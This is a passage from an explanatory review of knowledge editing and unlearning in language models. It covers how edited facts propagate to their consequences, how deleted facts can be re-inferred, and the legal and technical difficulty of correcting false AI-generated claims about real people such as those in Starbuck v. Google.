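The third and fourth rows differ only in the practice questions, so comparing them isolates the effect of practising the consequences. This practice adds 53 points for immediate answers on MQuAKE but only five on FictBio, where the changes are plausible and direct questions were nearly enough. FictBio may also be easier than it looks, because its test questions come from a benchmark that predates the invented people. The new person is therefore probably often the final answer, and a model that has learned the name well has most of what it needs.

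The difference is larger on the FictBio questions that require two or three new facts at once. The model trained on multi-step questions answered 71.9% of these correctly when answering immediately and 99.0% after reasoning, compared with 62.5% and 84.4% for the model trained on direct questions. On ReCoE, the two models averaged 78.9% and 65.5%, respectively, when answering immediately.

When the new facts were implausible, the model did much worse if it reasoned before answering. After one edit, it recalled the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, but called this "fictional" in its chain of thought and went back to what it had learned before. The researchers prevented most such reversals by including the teacher's reasoning in the training data. With realistic facts, however, including that reasoning lowered accuracy on questions that need several new facts from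 99.0% to 58.3%, because the student sometimes copied irrelevant steps from it.

Models edited with locate-and-edit methods often failed to give even the edited fact when they reasoned. With AlphaEdit, the edited model gave the new answer to 96.5% of the direct FictBio questions without a chain of thought, but to only 17.5% with one. Many current models reason by default, so a correction tested only without reasoning may fail in normal use.

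When the researchers replaced the stories with bare statements, the teacher treated the new fact as an instruction to play along with, and wrote in its reasoning that the fact conflicted with the real world. The student then learned the fact as a temporary assumption. This fits Slocum and colleagues' success with synthetic documents, since stories and synthetic documents both present a new fact in the kind of text models normally learn facts from.

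### Teaching a model to reason from a supplied fact

The problem is easier if the new fact is given with the question, because the model then only has to use it. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt after five worked examples. Each example contains a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer.

On counterfactual MQuAKE questions, this method raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy from 20.6% with the new fact alone to 87.3%, and GPT-J's from 67.2% to 81.7%. On RippleEdits, Vicuna rose from 82.0% to 89.8%, but GPT-J reached only 47.5%, slightly below MEMIT's 50.2%. The default examples came from MQuAKE itself, which could have given the method an unfair advantage on that benchmark. The advantage seems to have been small, since GPT-J still reached 80.8% with examples that GPT-4 wrote without seeing any from MQuAKE.

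Larger models gained less from the examples. GPT-4o scored 79.1% when told only to think step by step and 87.9% with the examples. The examples seem mostly to show small models a procedure that larger models already follow.

Zhao and colleagues also report 79.9% for GPT-J and 85.7% for Vicuna when all 3,000 cases are edited at once and software has to choose the facts for each prompt. These scores are suspiciously high, because conflicts between the 3,000 cases make about a third of the expected answers wrong, so an editor that applied every relevant edit would match only about 67% of them. Either the software missed some relevant edits or the scoring was lenient.

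Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on worked reasoning that starts from a supplied fact or passage. Their method, CoT2Edit, then uses reinforcement learning to reward right answers and the prescribed format. After this one round of training, a developer adds each new fact to a store outside the model's weights, and software puts the stored fact most similar to the question into the prompt.

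Fu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Falcon3 10B and Qwen3-14B. On MQuAKE, Llama 3 scored 92.0% on a measure that they interpret as multi-step reasoning, compared with 65.4% for the in-context method IKE. These scores are hard to compare with other work because the measure is probably much easier. MEMIT scored 64.0% on it, but 7.9% when Wang and colleagues tested it on MQuAKE's multi-step questions. The training data included the first 2,000 MQuAKE cases, so the models had trained on the relations in the test, even if not on the individual questions.

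A task that was absent from training gives better evidence of a general skill. In this task, the edit changes the sentiment a model expresses about a topic. Llama 3 scored 87.3% with 1,000 edits and 85.2% with 10,000. But an opinion has no strict consequences, so the test doesn't show whether the model can derive new facts. The training also changed some unrelated answers. Llama 3 kept 73.1% of them on the zsRE questions, compared with 100% for IKE.

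### Do larger networks help?

PropMEND's larger version improved only on familiar material. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) studied the effect of size more systematically in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*. Their hypernetwork takes in several facts and produces small added weights for a language model. They used Wikidata to make questions of one to four steps, such as where the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship was born, and kept three subject areas (philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering) out of training. The language models were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

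Test loss followed a power law, L = a × sizeᵇ, with a negative exponent b. For language model size, b was −0.226, so doubling the model multiplies the loss by 2^−0.226 = 0.855, a fall of about 14%. The table gives the fall per doubling, calculated the same way from the exponents.

| What doubles in size | Familiar areas | New areas | New areas, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, with the hypernetwork | 14% | 12% | 7% |
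| Language model, with added weights fine-tuned directly | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| Hypernetwork, width | 6% | 7% | 2% |
| Hypernetwork, number of layers | 6% | 6% | 3% |

Enlarging the language model helped about twice as much as enlarging the hypernetwork, and every kind of enlargement helped least with reworded questions in new areas. The hypernetwork has only a small advantage over direct fine-tuning in new areas.

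How much this result shows about propagation depends on whether the hypernetwork reads the facts at test time, which Dhankhar and colleagues describe inconsistently. They say in one place that the model answers without access to the facts, and in another that the added weights depend on facts supplied at test time. None of the test facts appeared in training, so if the hypernetwork didn't read them, the model can only have answered from what it had already learned, and the gain from a larger language model would partly reflect its wider knowledge of Wikidata. The researchers also state that they don't study knowledge editing. All their facts are true and none replaces an old answer, so the steady improvement doesn't predict how well a larger network would correct a false claim.

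### Practice on the tested relations

PropMEND's hypernetwork is trained on other facts and has to apply what it learned to a new one. Its weak results with new things and relations are therefore good evidence that most of its success comes from training on the relations in the test. Closure training and the story method don't depend on this kind of transfer because they train the model on the new fact itself, but the training material may then contain the consequence that the test asks about. The story method did about as well on reworded test questions (82.8% against 83.0% on MQuAKE), so the model hadn't just memorised the wording, though it may still have memorised the answers. A stricter test would leave one kind of consequence out of the training questions, such as those that require a list, and then ask only about that kind.

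A developer may not mind if a model works out the consequences during training instead of when a user asks, but the training needs to cover the consequences that matter to Vell. PropMEND would be a poor choice because neither of its datasets trains it on the consequences of a denial. The other two methods can start from any statement, including "Marta Vell has no criminal conviction", which should be easier to train than "Japan's official language has become Swedish" because it is more plausible.

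But both methods draw on the model's existing beliefs, and some of its beliefs about Vell are false. The background facts that the unedited model generates for its practice questions may include the claims that she resigned or spent eighteen months in prison. The teacher, which has the corrected story in its prompt, might reject the prison term, as might the consistency check in closure training. The resignation doesn't contradict the correction, so either method could reinforce it. The experiments assumed that the model's other beliefs were correct, which is reasonable when the prime minister changes but not when the original claim was invented. The developer would have to read the generated questions before training and remove those based on the old story.

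## Deleting one fact from a family tree

A developer could also delete the claim about Marta Vell's conviction without replacing it. Researchers call this unlearning and study it mostly for private or copyrighted material, partly because data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR can require erasure. RippleEdits and MQuAKE test inferences drawn from a new fact. After a deletion, the model may instead infer the deleted claim again if it still has enough of the facts that imply it.

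### How a deleted fact comes back

Suppose Ann is the mother of Ben and Cora. A developer deletes "Ann is Ben's mother" from a model, but "Ann is Cora's mother" and "Ben and Cora are full siblings" remain. Full siblings share both parents, so the deleted fact follows from the other two.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from what the model has left. If the model has lost the fact but keeps others that imply it, they call the deletion superficial. To test this, they needed data in which they could list every route back to a fact. Real databases had too many gaps, such as a country listed as another's neighbour but not the reverse. They therefore invented 100 people in four generations, with 400 family relationships of 11 kinds and 300 biographical facts (a birth year, a birthplace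 and a job for each person). They also wrote 48 rules for deriving relationships from one another. One of them brings Ben's mother back:

(C, mother, A) ∧ (B, sister, C) → (A, child, B)

If A is C's mother and C is B's sister, then B is A's child. For example, if Ann is Cora's mother and Cora is Ben's sister, then Ben is Ann's child. Since Ann is a woman, she is his mother.

The rules suit the invented families better than real ones. One fails for half-siblings, and another treats a man's children as his wife's too. As printed, two of the rules also count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child, which is probably a misprint.

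### The smallest set that has to go

If the model has each family tie in both directions, Ann's family involves six facts. There are two economical ways to make sure that the deleted fact stays deleted:

| Fact | Separate Cora from Ann | Separate Ben from Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's mother is Ann (the target) | Delete | Delete |
| Ann's child is Ben | Delete | Delete |
| Cora's mother is Ann | Delete | Keep |
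| Ann's child is Cora | Delete | Keep |
| Ben's sister is Cora | Keep | Delete |
| Cora's brother is Ben | Keep | Delete |

Each column deletes four facts. Wu and colleagues call such a set minimal, because restoring any one of the four would bring back the target. Most facts in their data have several minimal sets, and finding the one that best matches a given deletion can take impractically long. Their program therefore builds sets at random and removes unnecessary facts from each. It found between 6 and 17 different sets for more than half of the facts.

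They then score a deletion in two ways:

Recall = |D ∩ S| / |S|

Accuracy = |K \ (S ∪ D)| / |K \ S|

Recall is the share of the minimal set that the model lost, and accuracy is the share of all its other original facts that it kept. If there is more than one minimal set, both measures use the one of which the model lost the largest share.

If a method removes the top three facts in the table, it covers three quarters of the left-hand set and half of the right-hand one, so its recall is 75%. It keeps both facts outside the left-hand set, so its accuracy is 100%. But "Ann's child is Cora" and "Ben's sister is Cora" remain, and together they imply the target. If recall is calculated exactly, any value below 100% means the target can still be inferred, because a deletion that blocked every route would contain a whole minimal set.

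### What it cost to delete one fact

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the invented facts until they had memorised them. They then deleted 55 family facts, one at a time, by four methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the target fact, so that its answer becomes less probable.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers that probability, but limits how far the model drifts from the original.
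- The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the target fact, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
- Who's Harry Potter uses a similar copy to find the words that the extra training made more probable, and lowers their probability when the model answers.

Each method has a setting that can make deletion more thorough but also damage more of the other facts. The table shows average accuracy, the share of other facts that survived, when the researchers turned the setting up until recall reached at least 80%.

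| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even in the best result, 77%, the model lost roughly 160 of its 700 facts to delete one. The 80% recall standard is also lenient, because deleting a single fact can require deleting more than ten others, and missing one of them leaves a way to infer the deleted fact. When the researchers instead limited the loss to 20% of the other facts, the best recall was 75%. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much loss, so the damage came from trying to remove the facts that imply it.

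The models mainly lost facts similar to the deleted one. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent left more than 80% of the biographical facts intact but only about 60% of the family relationships. The larger models mostly did better than the smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better grasp how facts connect, but a comparison of four models from different generations cannot show this.

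### Cutting the routes in larger models

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with much larger models and the Harry Potter books. A model that no longer gives Ron and Ginny Weasley as siblings may still give Arthur and Molly as the parents of both, which implies that they are siblings. The researchers' software searches the model for chains of facts that imply the fact to be deleted, and another model checks that each chain does imply it. The software then picks a set of facts whose removal would break every chain it found, choosing the set in which the model has the lowest total confidence.

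They deleted 100 targets at once. The table shows results for one of their five deletion methods, a version of NPO that also trains on facts to be kept. "Routes weakened" is 0% if the model is as confident in every supporting chain as before, and 100% if it now gets at least one fact in each chain wrong.

| What they deleted | Qwen3.5 27B: routes weakened | Qwen3.5 27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: routes weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers unchanged |
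|---|---|---|---|---|
| The targets alone | 56% | 95% | 39% | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 95% | 61% | 100% | 20% |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 88% | 89% | 58% | 84% |

The minimum cut clearly gives the best balance here, but it did less well with the other four methods on Qwen3.5, where it left only 75 to 78% of nearby answers unchanged. With those methods, deleting the targets alone also weakened about 80% of the routes, possibly because the targets were the best-connected facts in the story and some supported each other.

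The search also missed some routes. It found chains for 93 to 96 of the 100 targets, while a knowledge graph built from the books supplied chains for all of them. The cut was less effective with more targets. Averaged over the five methods on Qwen3.5, the cut weakened 99% of the routes when there were 50 targets and 73% when there were 200.

### Changing a fact and its synonym

Deleting a fact would be easier if equivalent facts were deleted too. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) tested whether edits carry over to equivalent facts, using a model with 31 million weights trained from scratch on triples made of number codes. In one experiment, two relations always had matching values, as "is married" and "has a spouse" do. When the editing method ROME changed the value of one relation for a single subject, the edit always succeeded, and the matching relation also changed in 90% of cases.

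Deletion carried over much less reliably. The researchers fine-tuned the model to give the same answer for every subject on one of the relations, which removed the information in that relation. When they trained all the weights, the model lost the relation almost completely but kept its synonym almost intact, so anyone could still have recovered the deleted answers by asking about the synonym. Fine-tuning that restricted how the weights could change removed more of the synonym.

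In another experiment the link was indirect, as in "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer almost never changed where she lived, and deleting the employer relation had no effect either. The model had apparently memorised each residence separately. It could hold only about 80,000 people, compared with 120,000 in a dataset without such links, although a model that had learned the rule would have needed little extra capacity. This resembles the result of Hase and colleagues, whose model may never have linked schools to occupations. A real model is far larger and is trained on ordinary language, but any facts it stores separately in this way would also survive the deletion of the facts that imply them.

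### Removing an athlete's sport

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, suspected that many methods change how a model retrieves a fact for its answer but leave the fact itself in place. They used facts about 1,567 athletes in basketball, baseball and American football, and three models with seven to nine billion weights. To find where the models look up an athlete's sport, they trained small classifiers to predict the sport from the internal activity after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply from about layer 2 to layer 7 or 8. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward parts of those layers, and compared this with training parts chosen by causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used for ROME.

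The researchers first edited models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. When they then asked multiple-choice questions, the models edited at the lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the others. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly lost answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

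In a separate test, they removed the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the model still answered "basketball" for these players, and how often it was right about the other athletes.

| Parts of the model trained | Basketball, original wording | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
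| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
| The whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |

Training the lookup layers worked best, but training the whole model came close, so the table is stronger evidence against causal tracing as a guide than for the lookup layers. Guessing among the four sports would produce "basketball" 25% of the time, so rates of 11% and 20% suggest that the models had learned to avoid the answer, which isn't quite the same as losing the fact.

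A multiple-choice question changes the format but still asks for the deleted fact. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the models could infer the sport from an athlete's team, league or trophies, facts the deletion did not target.

### Whether the model does the reasoning

Wu and colleagues did not ask the models to do the deduction either. Their program applied the 48 rules to the facts that each model still had. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used other language models as judges to make the inferences, and concluded that existing methods delete much less than they appear to. Both studies show that a deleted fact can be worked out from what a model still holds, but neither shows that the model does so unaided.

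To name Ben's mother, a model would probably have to reason in two steps, recalling that his sister is Cora and then that Cora's mother is Ann. Each step starts from a name the model already has, so a model that writes out its reasoning could well succeed. A model that has to answer at once probably could not, because the family facts were all invented and taught by fine-tuning, and models fine-tuned on two invented facts have failed to combine them without written reasoning.

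Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, asked models multi-step questions after deletion, and the results depended heavily on the form of the question. In Qwen3 32B, the unlearning method NPO reduced accuracy by 59% on direct questions and 66% on chains of facts, but by only 16% on questions that require eliminating alternatives. Some of these elimination questions may give the answer away by naming the alternatives. More importantly, a chain such as "On which continent is the country of which he is a citizen?" depends on the deleted fact, so a right answer suggests that the fact survived rather than that the model rebuilt it from other facts. To test rebuilding, one could delete a fact from two copies of a model, delete the facts that support it from only one copy, and ask both to reason about the deleted fact.

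Wu and colleagues worry that someone could extract the two remaining facts from a model and infer the deleted one. A user can make that inference even if no model can. For example, if a model tells a user that Marta Vell spent eighteen months in prison for bribery, the user can infer that she was convicted.

### The false facts that support a false claim

Removing the facts that support a deleted family tie destroys correct knowledge, because those facts are true. But many of the facts that support Vell's conviction are false, so the developer wants them removed too. If the model still stored the prison sentence, it could infer the conviction again.

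Some routes combine a true fact with a false one. Suppose the model correctly holds that Vell was mayor of Orrin in 2021 and wrongly holds that a court convicted Orrin's mayor that year. Deleting either fact breaks the route. If the model's confidence is 0.6 in the true fact and 0.8 in the false one, the cut that Wang and colleagues use would delete the true one, because the model holds it with less confidence. That rule suits private information, where all the supporting facts may be true. For a false claim, the developer would have to set the weights by hand so that the cut tends to delete false facts. The deletion may still damage true facts close to the target, such as the length of Vell's term.

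How well deletion works also depends on how often the claim appeared in the training text. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. They then used gradient ascent to delete people's employers. For both groups, the models' score on direct questions fell below 20%. But when given the start of a biography, the models scored about 20 points higher at completing the employer for the people they had read about more often. Larger models kept more of this information. When the researchers instead trained the models to answer "I don't know", the score for completing biographies never fell below 98%. A model could therefore decline to discuss Vell's record and still include a conviction in a profile of her.

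A widely reported falsehood should be harder to delete than one about an obscure mayor. But if the model made up the mayor's bribery conviction, deleting it would still leave the model without information about her record, so it could generate the same claim again. The developer would do better to add the true statement as well.

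## False claims about real people: what a correction has to cover

Adding a true statement about Marta Vell helps only with the claims it covers. Her case centres on one false conviction, but real people have complained of many false claims at once. The nearest real case is that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, recount that ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. He apparently dropped his defamation suit in February 2024.

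### The outputs in Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google for defamation in October 2025. His complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), lists 22 outputs that he says Google's AI products generated between August and October of that year. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026 and noted that Google does not contend that the outputs are true. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to plead who received the outputs, what damage they did, or that Google knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were. At that stage the judge had to accept his allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win, so her ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable.

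The table lists seven of the pleaded outputs, all of them false according to Starbuck, and checks each against a single correction.

| Date in 2025 | Pleaded output | Would "He has no criminal convictions" rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | An ex-wife accused him of abuse | No, and he has only ever had one wife, to whom he is still married |
| 16 August | Stalking allegations led to a restraining order, a civil suit and criminal charges | No |
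| 19 August | Several women, including an ex-wife, made such allegations, which led to restraining orders | No |
| 19 August | A court convicted him of violating a restraining order | Yes |
| 19 August | He posed an "unacceptable level of risk", partly because of a "confirmed criminal record" | It removes one of the grounds |
| 9 October | He had a criminal record that included a 2001 assault conviction | Yes, apart from the other charges |
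| 17 October | He shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment | The plea, but not the shooting |

Even if a model were updated with everything that strictly follows from this correction, about half of these claims would remain. The developer would also have to state that Starbuck has been married only once, that no court has issued a restraining order against him, and that he has not shot anyone. The claims are logically unconnected, but they all fit the same false picture of a violent man with a criminal record.

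The outputs are also inconsistent. Google's Gemma chatbot gave Starbuck's invented ex-wife two different first names within four days. A model that had stored a false marriage would probably have given the same name each time, so there may be no triple such as (Starbuck, spouse, Heather) for a developer to edit. The model seems more likely to have made up new claims of the same kind whenever someone asked.

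*Starbuck v. Google LLC* describes outputs that cited the same nonexistent *Rolling Stone* article for claims of both domestic violence and illegal campaign finance practices. Correcting those two claims would leave the article available as support for others. In another exchange, Gemma withdrew one allegation when challenged, but in the same answer repeated that the accusers it had invented had made other allegations.

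Starbuck's complaint quotes many answers but seldom the whole conversation. A chatbot's replies depend on what came earlier in the conversation, so the chatbot may have based its risk assessment on a criminal record it had just made up, not on anything in its weights. In that case, an edit could prevent the assessment only by preventing the earlier false answer.

The outputs also don't show how well an edit works. Starbuck first asked Google to correct false statements in December 2023, and his lawyers sent letters on 31 July 2025 and on 12 August 2025, two days before the first of the 22 outputs. He alleges that Google did nothing. Adams did not have the letters, so he could not tell which claims they identified.

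James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, makes similar allegations about the AI summaries in Google's search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 a summary described him as serving a life sentence. When asked for his net worth, Google answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". He says he told Google that the claims were wrong, and that the life sentence claim reappeared in June 2026. A judge let part of the case proceed in September, but his allegations remain unproven. Someone checking a correction to Keene's criminal record might well leave out questions about his net worth.

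### One mistake behind many claims

One mistake about a person's role in events can produce several false claims. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described the German journalist Martin Bernklau as a criminal who had defrauded widows and escaped from a psychiatric institution, and added that it was unfortunate that someone with such a past had a family. Magnussen and Böhme explain in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* that Bernklau reports on court cases and that Copilot had attributed to him the crimes he covered. The best correction here would be "Martin Bernklau reported on these trials", because it explains why his name is linked to the crimes, which denying each crime would not do. Microsoft instead blocked his name, as OpenAI reportedly did with the name of the privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff. Blocking a name suppresses true statements along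 with false ones, without correcting the errors.

Magnussen and Böhme sort errors about people into eight kinds: fact, role, relation, identity, time, location, context and inference. An error can belong to several kinds at once. Mistaken identity is particularly hard to correct with locate-and-edit methods. Binns and Edwards mention an AI system that attributed a convicted terrorist's acts to Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert with the same name. The locate-and-edit method ROME computes its key from the name, so the two men would have nearly the same key, and an edit that removed the false claims about the expert could also remove true ones about the terrorist.

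### What Article 16 asks for

In Europe, Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets people ask the organisation that controls their personal data to correct inaccuracies without undue delay (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026, *Models in the dark*). If the organisation has shared the data, it must tell the recipients about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

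Personal data is any information about an identifiable person. On a plain reading, Vell's invented prison term is therefore inaccurate data, whether or not she can show that it follows from the conviction. Finding all such data is difficult. Binns and Edwards point out that a developer can check every possible query to a database. But a language model accepts any text and chooses its words partly at random, so nobody can list everything it might write about her.

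Correcting one fact about a person can require correcting others. The European campaign group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI asking it to correct a wrong date of birth given by ChatGPT. A new date of birth can change the person's age, the year they came of age and whether they are older than a colleague. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on birth-month questions suggest that ChatGPT could learn the right date and still give the wrong age, especially if it answered without first writing out the date.

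OpenAI generally maintains that its models "do not contain or store copies of information that they learn from". If that is right, there is no stored date to correct. After Italy's regulator briefly banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly because of inaccurate personal data, European regulators formed a task force on it. The task force had not issued final guidance when Binns and Edwards wrote in 2024. Its early suggestions included telling users that the output is probabilistic and may be made up, which would not correct the date.

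### Correcting the output or changing the model

Article 16 covers the model itself only if the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that it does not, because a model holds only fragments of words and abstract numbers that reflect patterns of language, not information about individuals. On that view, the right to correction would apply to the training text but not to the model, and a developer could argue that correcting the output is enough.

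Binns and Edwards reject each step of this argument. Some names, such as "Obama", are single tokens, and a model represents "Müller" differently depending on whether "Thomas" or "Gerd" comes before it. Encrypted text is unreadable too, but it is still personal data for anyone who has the key. A pattern such as "Obama" following "2008 US Presidential Election winner" is information about a person. They also cite ROME as evidence that facts sit in specific parts of a network. This is their weakest point, since later work disputes how well ROME's tracing method shows where to edit, and the old answer often survives an edit.

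They do accept the commissioner's argument for people with no online presence. If a model outputs "Mia Müller has lied" only because people with similar names often appear in such sentences, the output may not refer to anyone. This could apply to part of Vell's case. If the model generated the claim about her conviction from text about other mayors, it may contain no false data about her. But the model still outputs a false statement about her when a question identifies her as the mayor of Orrin. To correct it in the weights, the developer would have to add personal data that the model did not contain.

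Grasshoff and colleagues describe a similar disagreement over the remedy. They argue that measures that change only a model's input or output do not rectify the data inside it, and that users have found ways around them. Many regard full retraining on revised data as the most compliant method. Some legal scholars hold that a person can demand retraining, at least for erasure, while the French regulator holds that its very high cost can justify refusing an erasure request. The regulator would accept output measures when everything else is disproportionate. Grasshoff and colleagues also worry that a developer could refuse a request by declaring itself unable to identify the person within its model.

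Retraining is the more thorough way to correct a falsehood that a model learned from its training text. If the model made the falsehood up, the training text may contain no sentence to revise, and Magnussen and Böhme caution against expecting a model to correct an error if it has never seen the right information.

Changing the model is legally preferred, but in tests by Cohen and colleagues, models applied the consequences of new facts better when the facts were in the prompt than when they were edited into the weights. A product that reliably retrieved the correction about Vell might therefore answer more accurately than an edited model but comply less well with Article 16.

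### Editing every claim separately

Binns and Edwards propose knowledge editing as a way to implement rectification. They write that a ROME edit to the location of the Eiffel Tower would also change the answer to "Where is the famous 300m wrought-iron lattice tower?" This is optimistic, because ROME computes its key from the subject's name, which the question omits. Even a successful edit misses most consequences of the changed fact, so a developer might try to edit each false claim about a person separately.

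Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, tested whether several edits to facts about one person all hold. The CounterFact dataset averages 1.1 edits per subject, so it could hardly reveal a problem with multiple edits. The team built a dataset averaging 4.9 edits per subject, covering 4,503 subjects and 43 relations, such as a player's team and citizenship. They compared six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, making the same number of edits either to one subject or to different subjects.

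ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did much worse when several edits concerned the same subject. In a pilot test with MEMIT, success fell as the number of edits per subject rose from one to three, while unrelated facts and fluency hardly changed, so specificity scores would not reveal this failure. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues compared sequences in which the first and last edits shared a subject with sequences in which they did not. The first edit was much weaker when the last one concerned the same subject, so later edits were damaging earlier ones.

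ROME's formula predicts this, because two edits to Marta Vell use almost the same key. Suppose the correction "no conviction" makes the layer return (0, 2) for her key, and a second correction, "no prison sentence", then makes it return (3, 1). The first correction survives only if (3, 1) happens to produce it too. MEMIT can install both at once, but the layer can return only one value for each key. Without MEMIT's protection for existing facts, the best fit is the average of the two values, (1.5, 1.5), which may produce neither answer reliably. Duan and colleagues measured the keys for two edits to the same subject in GPT-J and found that their cosine similarity was close to 1.

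The other three methods, including MEND and ordinary fine-tuning, lost little, but they were generally less effective to begin with. Duan and colleagues offer no remedy. One candidate is to search for a single value that produces all of a person's corrected answers together. Corrections to a cluster of related claims may also interfere less than these edits did, because "no conviction" and "no prison sentence" support each other, unlike a new team and a new citizenship. The experiments tested neither possibility, and the models were small.

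The number of edits is also a problem. AlphaEdit withstood roughly 5,000 edits in a reproduction, which would be enough for 500 people at ten edits each. According to Binns and Edwards, Google processed around three million requests to remove search results in the first five years of the European right to be forgotten. They suggest weighing each request by the severity of the harm, which would put false claims of a conviction ahead of wrong birthplaces.

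A developer can also only edit claims that have already appeared. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the claim about a shooting first appears on 17 October, two months after the lawyers' last letter. A developer who had edited every claim known in August would not have edited this one.

### Checking related claims after a correction

Developers seem to do little public testing of whether corrections carry over to related claims. In 2024, Binns and Edwards found that providers preferred filters to editing or unlearning, if they offered any remedy. Magnussen and Böhme reviewed several widely cited surveys of privacy research on language models and found that none covered the accuracy of personal data. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, there is no standard way to verify that a model has unlearned something. Developers may run such tests privately, but outsiders have no agreed measure for judging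 a claim that a correction worked.

Anyone running such a test would have to repeat each question many times, because the model's answers vary. Suppose that a corrected model still mentions Vell's prison term in 2% of its answers to a question about her career. Someone who asks the question ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing the claim (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they would have to ask 149 times, and then do the same for questions about her resignation, her fitness for office and the list of convicted mayors.
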